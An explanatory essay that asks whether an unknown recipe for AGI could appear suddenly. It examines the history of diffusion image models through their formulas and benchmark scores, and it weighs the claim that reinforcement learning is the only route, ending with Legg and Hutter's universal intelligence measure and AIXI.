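# Could an unknown recipe for AGI appear suddenly, and is reinforcement learning the only plausible route?

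## What is being argued, and what would count as a sudden recipe for AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do, or learn to do, the range of intellectual work that people do. Researchers disagree about how to build one, including whether the method could come unexpectedly from research that almost nobody watches. Some people think it could because of diffusion models, image generators that learn to remove noise from pictures and can therefore turn pure noise into a new picture. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, whose work Quanta Magazine (2023) describes, developed the idea in an obscure 2015 paper, and about six years later it was behind the leading image generators. Others reply that the builders of AGI, unlike the builders of image generators, don't know what they are trying to compute, and that reinforcement learning (learning from reward) is the only serious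 candidate.

The definition of AGI is disputed. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes sets a high bar by describing an AGI as able to write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue with no human help. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, denies that general intelligence exists in people or in machines. The definition affects how sudden AGI's arrival looks, because a system that improves gradually for years can still cross a demanding threshold on a single day.

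### The basic machinery

A neural network is a large arrangement of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection has a strength, called a parameter, and the parameters determine the network's output for a given input. Training sets the parameters automatically. It starts from random values, measures how far the output is from what it should be, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this many millions of times. Frank Rosenblatt designed an early ancestor, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. Large networks now have hundreds of billions of parameters, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an overview from the AI news publication Transformer.

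Pretraining is the stage in which a network learns to predict the next piece of data across a huge existing collection, usually text from the internet and digitised books. The text supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. Predicting well is hard because the next word of a physics textbook, for example, depends on physics as well as grammar.

A language model is a network that has gone through this process. It writes by predicting one piece of text, adding it to the end, and predicting again. After pretraining it is called a base model, which is good at continuing a document but unreliable at following instructions. Developers therefore train it further on human ratings of its answers and on practice tasks. Most current language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The parameters normally stay fixed after training, so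 a model in use does not learn from its work as an employee would.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system without showing it the right answer. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result. Training then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The rule the system uses to pick its actions is its policy, and its estimate of how much reward lies ahead is its value function. The reward measures how well things went but doesn't identify which actions were responsible, so the system has to try different ones. AlphaZero, a 2017 program from the AI company DeepMind, learned this way without studying human games and beat specialised programs at several board games. Language models are now also trained with a version called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the model's output, for example by testing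 whether its code works.

### The two arguments

The numbered versions here are reconstructions of views from forum debate, and the wording belongs to no one author. The diffusion argument runs:

1. Shortly before diffusion models became the best image generators, most observers did not expect it.
2. Researchers had published the core idea years earlier, and few people had paid attention.
3. So a method that few people follow can become the best one within a few years.
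4. Nothing about AGI rules out the same pattern.
5. So an unknown recipe for AGI could appear suddenly.

The missing-equation argument is a reply to it:

1. Image generation had a known equation, which stated what a generator should achieve.
2. Researchers could try many methods against that fixed target, and diffusion was one that worked.
3. AGI has no such equation.
4. RL is the only framework that states the problem of pursuing goals in general.
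5. So RL is the main candidate for AGI, and the history of diffusion gives little reason to expect a rival from nowhere.

Alex Irpan (2022), a machine-learning researcher, comes close to the opening steps of the diffusion argument. He observed that image generation had advanced through a different paradigm (a family of systems with its own objective and learning rule) rather than through better versions of the earlier leaders, and he thought the jump looked discontinuous. He forecast that diffusion would spread to other kinds of data, such as audio and video, but did not extend the forecast to AGI. He also remarked that several groups had built comparable image generators at about the same time, as people working on the same problem tend to do, which makes "most observers" an important qualifier. Chan, in *Diffusion Models*, recalls spending 2022 learning to draw with no idea that AI art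 was coming, which is good evidence about the public but poor evidence about specialists.

Byrnes accepts the conclusion for a different reason. He cites the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as proof that there is a far more powerful learning algorithm that nobody yet understands. He concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a lot of money at stake.

On the other side, *AGI and the RL lottery*, an unsigned essay, states most of the case for RL outright. It argues that AGI is about coping with novelty, that only a few ways of learning allow this, and that only RL among them has a solid record of finding superhuman strategies. It says supervised learning, in which a system copies correct examples, "will never yield a generalist policy". The forum post *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* approaches the missing equation differently, arguing that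 a network can keep getting better at prediction without the training procedure aiming at intelligence. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems that its author thinks scaling will not solve, including continual learning and hierarchical planning (breaking a big goal into smaller ones).

Both lists contain weak steps. The diffusion argument concludes only that a recipe could appear, which is true of almost anything, so it becomes interesting only with a probability attached. It also conflates a method nobody has invented with one that has been published and ignored by nearly everybody. Diffusion was a case of neglect, so it is better evidence about promising papers already in print than about ideas nobody has had.

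The missing-equation argument rests on the premise that AGI has no equation, which is false as stated. *AGI is what you want it to be* recounts that Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical definition of an AGI agent, in 2000. No computer can run AIXI, so the premise must be that AGI lacks a *usable* equation. The argument's last step is also weak, because a framework that states a problem need not contain the method that solves it.

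The two conclusions are also compatible, since someone can believe in RL and in an undiscovered ingredient. *AGI and the RL lottery*, for example, goes on to say that language models are too bulky for the best RL methods and that something is probably missing in the architecture.

### The four parts of a recipe

A recipe is everything needed to build a system. Its four parts are an objective, a learning rule, an architecture, and data with compute (the amount of calculation available for training).

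Suppose a baker wants to copy a rival's loaf. The objective is a score for how different the two loaves taste, which the baker tries to minimize. The learning rule is how the baker changes the next batch after tasting this one, for instance by altering the amount of water and keeping the change if the difference shrinks. The architecture is the set of things that can vary, such as flour, water, rising time and whether the oven has steam, and how they combine. Without steam, the baker can't make some crusts, however long they practise. The data are the rival's loaves, and the compute is the number of batches the baker can make.

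If the baker instead aims for the highest sales, the kitchen stays the same but there is no longer a loaf to copy. The baker can tell from the sales figures that Tuesday's batch did well, but not why, and may end up with better bread than the rival's or with something sweet and cheap that sells. The difference between copying a loaf and aiming for sales is roughly the difference between pretraining and RL.

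Diffusion gave neural networks a new objective, removing noise, but they still learned by the same kind of small corrections as before. Eric Jang (2022), a robotics researcher, describes generative modelling as driven by compute and built on a standard large network, to which researchers can add diffusion or one of several alternatives. If he is right, much of what looked like one method's success came from the compute and network that its rivals also used.

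An "unknown recipe" can therefore mean one unknown part or four. Scott Alexander, in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), treats the history of AI as a family tree and asks how recent an ancestor AGI and today's language models will share. He expects AGI to use neural networks, and probably deep learning (training networks with many layers), so a new paradigm might not branch off until the transformer. Demis Hassabis, who heads DeepMind, gives about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, according to the publication Transformer. Neither view requires starting from nothing. Byrnes's view comes close to requiring that, because he expects a very different learning algorithm.

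### Three meanings of "sudden"

A new method can replace an older one without any unusual rise in what the best systems can do. The invented scores in this table, which are on a scale with no upper limit, show how.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 64 | 65 |
| New method | none | 5 | 12 | 25 | 45 | 70 | 80 |
| Best available | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

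In year 6 the new method overtakes the old one. This is a lineage change, meaning that the best system now comes from a different line of research than the previous best. A newspaper reader in year 5 would probably never have heard of the new method, and would be shocked when it won a year later. But the bottom row rises by 10 every year, so anyone who had extended that trend in year 5 would have predicted the year 6 value exactly.

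Suppose instead that the new method scores 95 in year 6. The best score then rises by 35 in one year, which would have taken three and a half years at the old pace. This is a frontier jump, a single rise far larger than the past trend predicts. A slope change is smaller at first. The best score might go from 60 to 75, then 90, then 105, gaining 15 a year instead of 10. After only the first year, nobody could tell a slope change from a small jump, but within a few years the faster pace would raise the score more than a one-time gain of five extra points.

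Alexander and Byrnes both take seriously the possibility that AGI needs a new paradigm, but they disagree about what would follow. Alexander guesses that research labs will turn to new paradigms when language models stop improving, and that progress will then resume from the same place at the same rate, which would be little more than a lineage change. Byrnes expects a huge frontier jump, in which the new method goes from seemingly irrelevant to far beyond human ability with very little further research. In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, one commenter objected that developers might combine the new method with language models, which would smooth the transition. The diffusion argument should worry people planning for gradual change, and only a frontier jump or a steep slope change would make much difference to them.

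### What "RL is the only route" can mean

In the narrow sense, RL is a family of algorithms that adjust a policy or a value function from reward. In the broad sense, it is any learning from the consequences of action. Suppose a robot pushes cups around a table and records how they move. It uses these records to learn a world model, which predicts how a situation changes, including in response to actions. When asked to bring a cup to the edge, the robot tries out pushes inside the model and carries out the one that works there. This is RL only in the broad sense, because the robot learned from what its pushes did but never used reward to adjust a policy or a value function.

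"RL is the only route to AGI" is a risky claim in the narrow sense, because a single system like that robot would refute it if it became general enough. In the broad sense, the claim is hard to refute and so less informative, because hardly anyone proposes an AGI that never learns from what it does. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and a prominent critic of language models as a path to AGI, wants to pair a world model with a second system that acts and learns from the consequences. His programme competes with language models but still fits the broad claim.

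Even the narrow sense of RL is not sharply defined. Evolution strategies randomly vary a network and favour the variants that score well. *AGI and the RL lottery* counts them as a rival to RL, although they also use a score to improve a policy.

"Route" is just as ambiguous. RL could be a finishing stage for a model that got most of its knowledge from human text, which is how Transformer describes current practice, or it could be the source of the intelligence itself. David Silver, who led DeepMind's RL research, has raised over a billion dollars for Ineffable Intelligence, a company pursuing the second approach with systems that learn from experience and do not imitate human data. If language models with a little RL on top succeed, that would show that RL is useful, and perhaps necessary, but it would not show that Silver's approach works.

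### What would count as evidence

A 2025 forum dispute shows how easily a test of such claims can go wrong. *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* warned about new designs such as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a network with only 27 million parameters that reportedly did very well on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, after about 1,000 training examples. The poster gave a roughly 75% chance that, before February 2026, someone would release a model from this line of research that matched GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, at language with at most a tenth of its parameters. One reader put the chance at 10%. Another pointed out that the size limit ruled out almost nothing, because GPT-4 was rumoured to have 1.8 trillion parameters and ordinary models with about 70 billion already performed about as well.

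Then ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, examined the system. A commenter summarised its finding that an ordinary transformer did about as well as the new architecture. The result was real, but the new architecture was not what produced it. The poster became less confident of a very rapid rise but still thought the line of research deserved concern. Changing one part of a recipe while keeping the rest fixed is a much better test than an impressive score.

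The most useful evidence for assessing the diffusion argument is a series of scores from before and after a change of method. A frontier jump on the way to AGI is more plausible if image quality rose far above its trend when diffusion took over, or if other technologies often leap ahead of their trends. It is less plausible if diffusion arrived roughly on trend and specialists could watch it improve for years. A small system that beat much larger ones across many unrelated tasks, and kept improving as it grew, would be strong evidence for such a jump even without a historical precedent.

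The missing-equation argument would be stronger if attempts to write a trainable objective for general intelligence kept failing, if models trained only to predict hit limits that RL removes, and if the proposed alternatives turned out to need reward-driven learning. It would be weaker if pretraining supplied nearly all of the ability and RL merely brought it out. A broadly capable system that plans with a world model and never adjusts a policy from reward would refute the narrow version of the argument but not the broad one.

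## How did diffusion models arrive, and how sudden was it?

To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to real pictures, and the network learns to estimate the noise in the result. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues borrowed the idea from physics in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). In physics, diffusion slowly destroys structure, as when a drop of ink spreads through water.

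### How the method works

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the method the form that later systems built on. They convert each pixel's brightness from a whole number between 0 and 255 to a value between −1 and 1, and they use 1,000 noise levels. The noisy picture at level t is

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the original picture. The noise ε is a separate random number for each pixel, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The number ᾱ_t ("alpha-bar") controls the mix of picture and noise. It is close to 1 at the first level, where the picture hardly changes, and so small by the last level that the formula multiplies the original by only about 0.006.

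The formula combines a series of small steps into one. Step t adds noise with variance β_t, which rises linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. If α_t is 1 − β_t, then ᾱ_t is the product of all the α values up to t. Training can therefore use any noise level without running the steps before it.

Take one fairly bright pixel with x_0 = 0.8, at a level where ᾱ_t = 0.25, and suppose the noise is ε = −0.4. Then

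x_t = √0.25 × 0.8 + √0.75 × (−0.4) = 0.4 − 0.346 ≈ 0.054

The network receives 0.054 and the level t, and has to recover the noise, −0.4. It can't do so from this pixel alone, because a mid-grey pixel (x_0 = 0) with noise of 0.06 and a dark pixel (x_0 = −0.5) with noise of 0.35 both give almost the same value. It also has to use the neighbouring pixels. If they look like part of a bright sky, the most likely explanation is a bright pixel with negative noise. The network's only task is to estimate noise, but to do it well it has to learn what pictures look like.

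The objective is the squared error of the estimate:

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Here ε_θ(x_t, t) is the network's estimate of the noise, θ stands for the network's parameters, and the bars mean that we square the error at each pixel and add up the results. If the network guesses −0.3 for the example pixel, that pixel adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the total. Rearranging the noising formula turns the same guess into an estimate of the original brightness, (0.054 + 0.866 × 0.3) / 0.5 ≈ 0.63, which is noticeably too dark. Training repeats this with a random picture, noise level and noise each time.

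In principle the network could turn pure noise into a picture in one go. But many different pictures could lie under heavy noise, and a network that minimizes squared error answers with something like their average, which is a blur. Sampling therefore works down through the levels one at a time:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · (x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t · z

Here z is fresh noise and σ_t sets its size. In Ho and colleagues' schedule, ᾱ_t passes 0.25 near level 367. With a correct estimate of −0.4, the example pixel moves from 0.0536 to 0.0572 and then receives fresh noise with a typical size of 0.086. One step makes almost no visible difference, but the small corrections add up over hundreds of steps, and broad shapes appear before details. Each picture takes 1,000 passes through the network.

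### An objective without the rest of its recipe

In 2015 Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the objective, in a more complicated form than the squared error above. They tested it on a two-dimensional spiral, short binary sequences, handwritten digits, tiny photographs and a few kinds of texture. They measured performance by log likelihood, which is roughly how much probability a trained model assigns to real examples it wasn't trained on.

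On handwritten digits, diffusion scored 317 bits, slightly below the 325 of a generative adversarial network (GAN), a method that later dominated image generation. In a GAN, one network makes pictures while a second, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by training against the other. On artificial images of overlapping circles, diffusion scored 1.489 bits per pixel, beating the previous best of 1.244. So it was close to its rivals from the start, at least on easy data. Yet five years later, Ho and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had shown a diffusion model producing high-quality images.

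Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, reached nearly the same objective from a different starting idea. They wanted a network to learn the score, the direction in which to nudge every pixel to make the picture more probable. Following the score from a random starting point should lead to a realistic picture. But realistic pictures fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrangements, and elsewhere the network has no examples to learn the score from.

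Song and Ermon solved this by adding noise at ten strengths, which spreads the examples into the empty regions, and training one network on all ten. Sampling took 100 small steps at each strength, from strongest to weakest. When they used only the weakest noise, the system failed to produce reasonable images. They argued that the 2015 method had not scaled because its training, unlike theirs, had to simulate chains of thousands of steps.

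The core of their training formula was older than either paper. In 2011, Pascal Vincent published the connection between removing noise and estimating the score.

By 2019 the usual test of an image generator was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It passes real and generated pictures through a network that recognises objects, and compares the statistics of the features that come out:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

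The μ terms are the average features of the real (r) and generated (g) pictures, the Σ terms describe how the features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower score is better, and zero means the two sets have identical statistics. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 tiny training photographs in ten categories, Song and Ermon's model scored 25.32. In their comparison, the best rival that used no category labels scored 18.9, and BigGAN, a large GAN that did use labels, scored 14.73. Their model ranked first among those without labels on an older measure, the Inception Score.

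In June 2020 Ho and colleagues joined the two lines of work by showing that estimating the noise and estimating the score are the same task up to a known factor, so results from one line carried over to the other. Their network had an FID of 13.51 when trained on the full probability formula that descended from the 2015 paper. Training it on the plain squared error instead, which changed only the weighting of the objective, cut the FID by about three quarters, to 3.17. The plain version puts less weight on nearly clean pictures, so training focuses more on the harder, noisier ones.

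They also supplied the architecture, a U-Net with added attention layers. The U-Net, a 2015 design from medical imaging, shrinks a picture to capture its overall layout and then enlarges it to restore detail. The attention layers let distant regions of the picture influence each other. The compute was modest. The CIFAR-10 model had 35.7 million parameters and trained in 10.6 hours on hardware comparable to eight high-end graphics processors. Some components dated from 2017 and 2018, so nobody could have built exactly this system in 2015. Still, a shortage of computing power can't explain much of the five-year wait, and neglect probably explains a good deal of it.

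On larger pictures, Ho and colleagues claimed only a quality similar to that of ProgressiveGAN, a system from about two years earlier. The comparison used LSUN, a collection of photographs sorted by subject, at 256×256 pixels. On churches, their model scored 7.89 and ProgressiveGAN scored 6.42 (lower is better). Newer GANs did much better than both.

### Overtaking the GANs, and adding text

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) acknowledged in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* that GANs still led on most image tasks. They suspected this was because researchers had spent years refining GAN architectures, and because GANs could give up variety to produce more convincing pictures. Both advantages looked transferable to diffusion models.

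Dhariwal and Nichol changed one feature of the network's architecture at a time and kept what helped, including attention at more scales and a building block taken from BigGAN. Together, these changes lowered FID from 13.21 to about 10.2 in a test on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in a thousand categories.

For the second advantage, they developed classifier guidance. A separate network learns to recognise the category of a noisy picture. At every sampling step, the sampler uses this network to work out which small changes would make the picture look more like, say, a corgi, and nudges it in that direction. At 256×256 pixels, this improved FID from 10.94 to 4.59. Nudging ten times harder worsened FID to 9.11 because the pictures became too alike.

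The best GAN on that test, BigGAN-deep, scored 6.95. Diffusion without guidance scored worse, at 7.49, even with a second network that enlarged small pictures. Diffusion therefore needed guidance to beat BigGAN-deep. Guidance doesn't fit neatly into the four-part recipe, because it left the diffusion objective unchanged and changed how the trained network was used, with help from labelled data and another network.

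Dhariwal and Nichol also suggested steering the image generator with a caption instead of a category. In 2022 OpenAI's DALL·E 2, Google's Imagen and the freely downloadable Stable Diffusion made that idea famous. They mainly added data and compute to the recipe, training on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures from the web. They also added networks that turned a caption into numbers the image generator could use. Stable Diffusion ran the noising and denoising on a compressed version of the picture, which reduced the computation enough for it to run on a good home computer.

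### Did the frontier jump?

The table compares diffusion models with their strongest rivals. The CIFAR-10 scores are for systems without labels. The scores for larger images come from Dhariwal and Nichol, who recalculated most of the older results with the same code.

| Test | Year | Best diffusion FID | Best rival FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2019 | 25.32 | 12.42 (AutoGAN) |
| CIFAR-10 | June 2020 | 3.17 | 3.26 (StyleGAN2 with adaptive augmentation, first draft) |
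| CIFAR-10 | End of 2020 | 2.20 | 2.92 (StyleGAN2 with adaptive augmentation, final version) |
| LSUN bedrooms, 256×256 | 2020 | 4.89 | 2.35 (StyleGAN) |
| LSUN bedrooms, 256×256 | 2021 | 1.90 | 2.35 (StyleGAN) |
| LSUN cats, 256×256 | 2020 | 17.1 | 7.25 (StyleGAN2) |
| LSUN cats, 256×256 | 2021 | 5.57 | 7.25 (StyleGAN2) |
| ImageNet, 128×128 | 2021 | 2.97 | 3.36 (LOGAN, a GAN) |
| ImageNet, 256×256 | 2021 | 3.94 | 6.95 (BigGAN-deep) |

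Diffusion models caught up extremely fast. Their score on cats fell by two thirds in about a year. On ImageNet at 256×256, the same two OpenAI researchers went from 12.26 to 3.94 in a few months, reaching the lower score with guidance and the enlarging network combined. For the diffusion argument, though, the important number is the best score from any method, which improved much less.

On CIFAR-10, diffusion models and GANs made the same leap in the same month. The best score without labels improved from 12.42 in 2019 to about 3 in mid-2020. *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020), by Karras, Aittala and colleagues, addressed a weakness of GANs trained on small collections of pictures, where the discriminator memorises the real pictures and stops giving useful feedback. Their remedy was to distort the pictures the discriminator sees, more often when it shows signs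 of memorising and less often when it doesn't. This improved the score of StyleGAN2, a leading GAN, from 8.32 to 5.33, and tuning for CIFAR-10 brought it to 2.92.

The first draft of that work had reported 3.26, which Ho and colleagues beat with 3.17. The final version was ahead of diffusion again, until Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues reached 2.20 with diffusion in November 2020, in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*. Without diffusion, the record at the end of the year would probably have been 2.92, still most of the way down from 12.42. Karras and colleagues concluded that CIFAR-10 had always been a test of learning from limited data, so part of the leap came from removing an obstacle specific to that test. They also noted that three other groups had independently found the same central trick.

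On ImageNet at 128×128, the improvement from BigGAN-deep (6.02) to LOGAN (3.36), both GANs, was nearly seven times as large as the improvement from LOGAN to diffusion (2.97). The case for a jump is better at 256×256, where a GAN design from 2018 still held the record in 2021 and diffusion cut its score by more than 40%. There are too few data points to say what the earlier trend predicted for 2021. The improvement there may be a modest frontier jump, or a change in slope after GAN researchers had stopped making progress on that test.

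Diffusion was clearly a lineage change, but on these scores it was at most a small frontier jump. This is close to the pattern in the previous section's invented table. Irpan's impression of a discontinuity in 2022 may still be right, because FID doesn't measure what most impressed people that year.

### What FID misses

The 2022 systems could draw what users described, such as an astronaut on a horse, including combinations that had never been photographed. FID doesn't measure whether an image matches its caption. A generator that ignored every caption could still score well if its images as a group resembled real ones. The scores above therefore can't rule out a jump in the ability to follow descriptions.

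FID also doesn't measure only how good pictures look. Dhariwal and Nichol compared samples from BigGAN-deep, with an FID of 6.95, to samples from their own diffusion model, with an FID of 4.59, and judged the two similar in visual quality. The diffusion samples were more varied, and included close-ups of ostrich heads, single flamingos and a tench (a fish that people usually photograph in an angler's hands) with nobody holding it. The added variety was a real improvement, but a viewer would hardly have seen it as the start of a new era.

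The score depends on choices unrelated to the generator. Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 when they compared their pictures with CIFAR-10's training photographs and 5.24 when they used its test photographs. Karras and colleagues got 2.92 with the standard calculation and 7.01 with fewer pictures and a different reference set. These differences are so large that a lead of 0.09 means little. Comparing with the training photographs is also flawed because a generator that copied them would get an almost perfect score.

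Wang, Zhang and Luo (2024), in *Unified Directly Denoising for Both Variance Preserving and Variance Exploding Diffusion Models*, raise another concern, that FID could unfairly favor some generators. The network that calculates FID learned its features from ImageNet, and these generators train with the help of another network that did too. Wang and colleagues avoided that help and reported a CIFAR-10 FID of 1.65 for their own diffusion system, about half of Ho and colleagues' 2020 score.

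Diffusion was still well behind in 2020 when judged by log likelihood, the standard measure in 2015. On CIFAR-10, Ho and colleagues' diffusion model needed up to 3.75 bits to encode each colour value of a pixel, while the Sparse Transformer, which predicts a picture piece by piece, needed 2.80. Ho and colleagues found that more than half of their model's bits went on details too fine to see. Someone who tracked only likelihood would have missed the rise of diffusion, and anyone hoping to spot the next such method in a table of results faces the same difficulty.

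### Was diffusion the only route to good images?

The best-known alternative to diffusion is autoregressive generation, which turns a picture into a sequence of pieces and predicts each piece from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts text. OpenAI's first DALL·E worked this way in early 2021. Google's Parti did too, in June 2022, and its pictures were about as good as those from Imagen, the diffusion system Google had announced the month before. The two systems were trained with different objectives, but both used a huge network and a huge collection of captioned pictures.

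GANs had not reached their limit when most researchers moved to diffusion. GigaGAN, a 2023 GAN with about a billion parameters, generated pictures from captions at a quality comparable to the early versions of Stable Diffusion. It took a fraction of a second per picture because it needed only one pass through the network. Its results suggest that some of the apparent gap between the methods in 2022 came from researchers putting more effort into diffusion.

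In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and described it as autoregressive, unlike its earlier diffusion-based DALL·E systems. The new generator was much better at writing legible text inside pictures and at following long instructions. OpenAI had done more than most to establish diffusion, yet it released a leading image generator of another kind about four years after publishing "Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis".

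Diffusion is still in use. *Jumping Up and Down* (Shenfeld, Baptista and Peluchetti, 2026) describes it as highly developed for images and video, and researchers are now extending it to language. Companies that sell image generators publish little about how their products work, and a product can combine methods, so it is hard to say how many of the leading systems in 2026 rely on diffusion alone.

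Even the details of the objective are still open. Ho and colleagues found early on that predicting the clean picture gave worse results than predicting the noise, but Shenfeld and colleagues cite papers from 2026 that argue for predicting the clean data. Sampling has also become faster. By 2021 Dhariwal and Nichol could beat BigGAN-deep at 256×256 with 25 sampling steps, and in 2024 Wang and colleagues reached a CIFAR-10 score of 2.53 with one step.

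All this supports Jang's view that compute and a large standard network accounted for much of the progress. The choice of objective still mattered, because the squared-error objective is stable and easy to train, whereas GAN training can collapse without careful tuning, and a method that is easier to use attracts more people to improve it. The later rivals also benefited from knowing what diffusion had achieved. But if diffusion had stayed obscure, good image generators would probably have come anyway, perhaps a year or two later.

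### What the case can show

The history of diffusion models shows that a good objective can go almost unused for years. Vincent's formula was nine years old when Ho and colleagues got it to work well, and the 2015 paper was five years old. Both were public, and Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had presented the 2015 method at a major conference and released their code.

Diffusion's promise would have been hard to recognise in advance. Song and Ermon discuss several other methods from the same years that also built pictures step by step, such as infusion training and variational walkback. Those methods tended to produce blurry images, and so did the 2015 version of diffusion. A forecaster in 2018 would have had a list of similar ideas and little reason to pick the right one. Looking back only at the one that succeeded makes neglected ideas seem more promising than they are on average.

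Specialists had some warning. In June 2020, anyone who followed the field could see that diffusion models matched the best GANs on small images, and about a year later they beat GANs on large ones. The products that surprised the public came another year later. Two years is enough time for researchers to notice and respond, but it is short for a government or a school system.

Diffusion models went from competitive to dominant quickly, largely because of the task. Image generation is a single task with an almost unlimited supply of finished examples and a score that a computer can calculate automatically, so a researcher could train a small model overnight and know in the morning whether an idea had helped. In a field where each experiment takes months, or where people disagree about whether the results are better, a neglected idea would probably take much longer to do the same.

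## Does AGI lack an equation that image generators had?

AIXI contradicts the premise that AGI has no equation. In 2007, Hutter and Shane Legg published a related formula that scores the intelligence of any agent, although no computer can evaluate it. The formula for image generation was also less complete than the argument suggests.

### Where an image generator gets its target

Take a collection of ten pictures, seven of cats and three of dogs, and a crude model that only assigns a probability to each kind. Maximum likelihood means choosing the parameters that make the collection as probable as possible. For N pictures, training maximizes

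(1/N) · Σ_i log p_θ(x_i)

Here p_θ(x_i) is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to picture i. With logarithms to base 2, a model that gives cats and dogs 0.5 each scores −1. A model that gives cats 0.9 scores about −1.10, because it gives dogs only 0.1 and the collection has three of them. The best possible score, about −0.88, goes to the model that gives cats 0.7 and dogs 0.3, their actual shares. Calculating the score doesn't require a definition of a cat or a good picture.

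Real image generators work with arrangements of pixels, but the principle is the same. The right answers for the denoising loss also come from the data, since the program records the noise it adds. Language model pretraining applies maximum likelihood to the next piece of text.

This still isn't an equation for good pictures. A model that memorised its training pictures would get an excellent likelihood on them but never draw anything new. People want new pictures that resemble the old ones in the right ways, and the architecture and training procedure have to determine those ways because the formula doesn't. Image generation had a computable substitute for its goal and an enormous supply of examples, which turned out to be enough.

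### What no collection of data contains

Recorded human work is a reasonable target for a system that only has to do what people already do, but it becomes a worse one as the goal moves further from what was recorded. If the records are amateur chess games, the model that matches them best will play like an amateur and make the same kinds of blunders. Recorded work also can't include a proof that nobody has found.

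In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, AI researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski debate this question. Demski accepts that pretraining alone is limited, at best, to what people can produce in large amounts. Training on human ratings raises that limit to what people can recognise as good, and many people can recognise a good proof or novel that they couldn't have written. Automatic checking raises the limit again because nobody has to judge the answer, but it works directly only on tasks that a program can grade. Demski expects some of the improvement to carry over to other tasks.

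The first ceiling is less strict than it sounds, because predicting text can require more knowledge than writing it. Someone writing up an experiment copies the result from an instrument, but a model predicting the write-up has to infer the result. Demski also cites an experiment in which researchers trained language models only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the models could sometimes write the function's code, which was not in the training data. But a perfect predictor continuing an amateur's game should still predict the amateur's next move, even if it could find a better one, because the objective rewards only accurate prediction.

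### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to write down an objective that doesn't depend on human examples. They started from experts' informal definitions of intelligence and boiled them down to the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is the universal intelligence of an agent π. An agent is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
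- μ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. The sum Σ runs over every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short loop prints them all.
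- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

In one of Legg and Hutter's environments, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if it is right. Always guessing one head is best with fair coins, but if the coins were biased, a good agent would notice from the results and change its guess.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Nearly everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. Legg and Hutter want agents that bet on simple explanations to score well on average, so they give simple environments more weight.

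Imagine that only two environments exist, with complexities of 2 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/4 and 1/32.

| Agent | Value in the 2-bit environment | Value in the 5-bit environment | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9/4 + 0.1/32 ≈ 0.228 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5/4 + 0.9/32 ≈ 0.153 |

B has the higher unweighted average, 0.7 against 0.5, but A scores higher overall because the simpler environment counts eight times as much. For a similar reason, Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Chess is a fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue could do nothing in the simple ones.

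AIXI, which Hutter had already proposed, is the agent with the highest possible Υ. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives a rule for its next action that amounts to

next action = argmax_a max_p Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q)

Here q is a program that could be the environment, and the sum includes only programs that would have produced everything the agent has seen. The length of q is ℓ(q), p is a plan that begins with action a, and V(p, q) is the reward p would collect from q up to a chosen time limit. "Argmax" means the action with the largest total.

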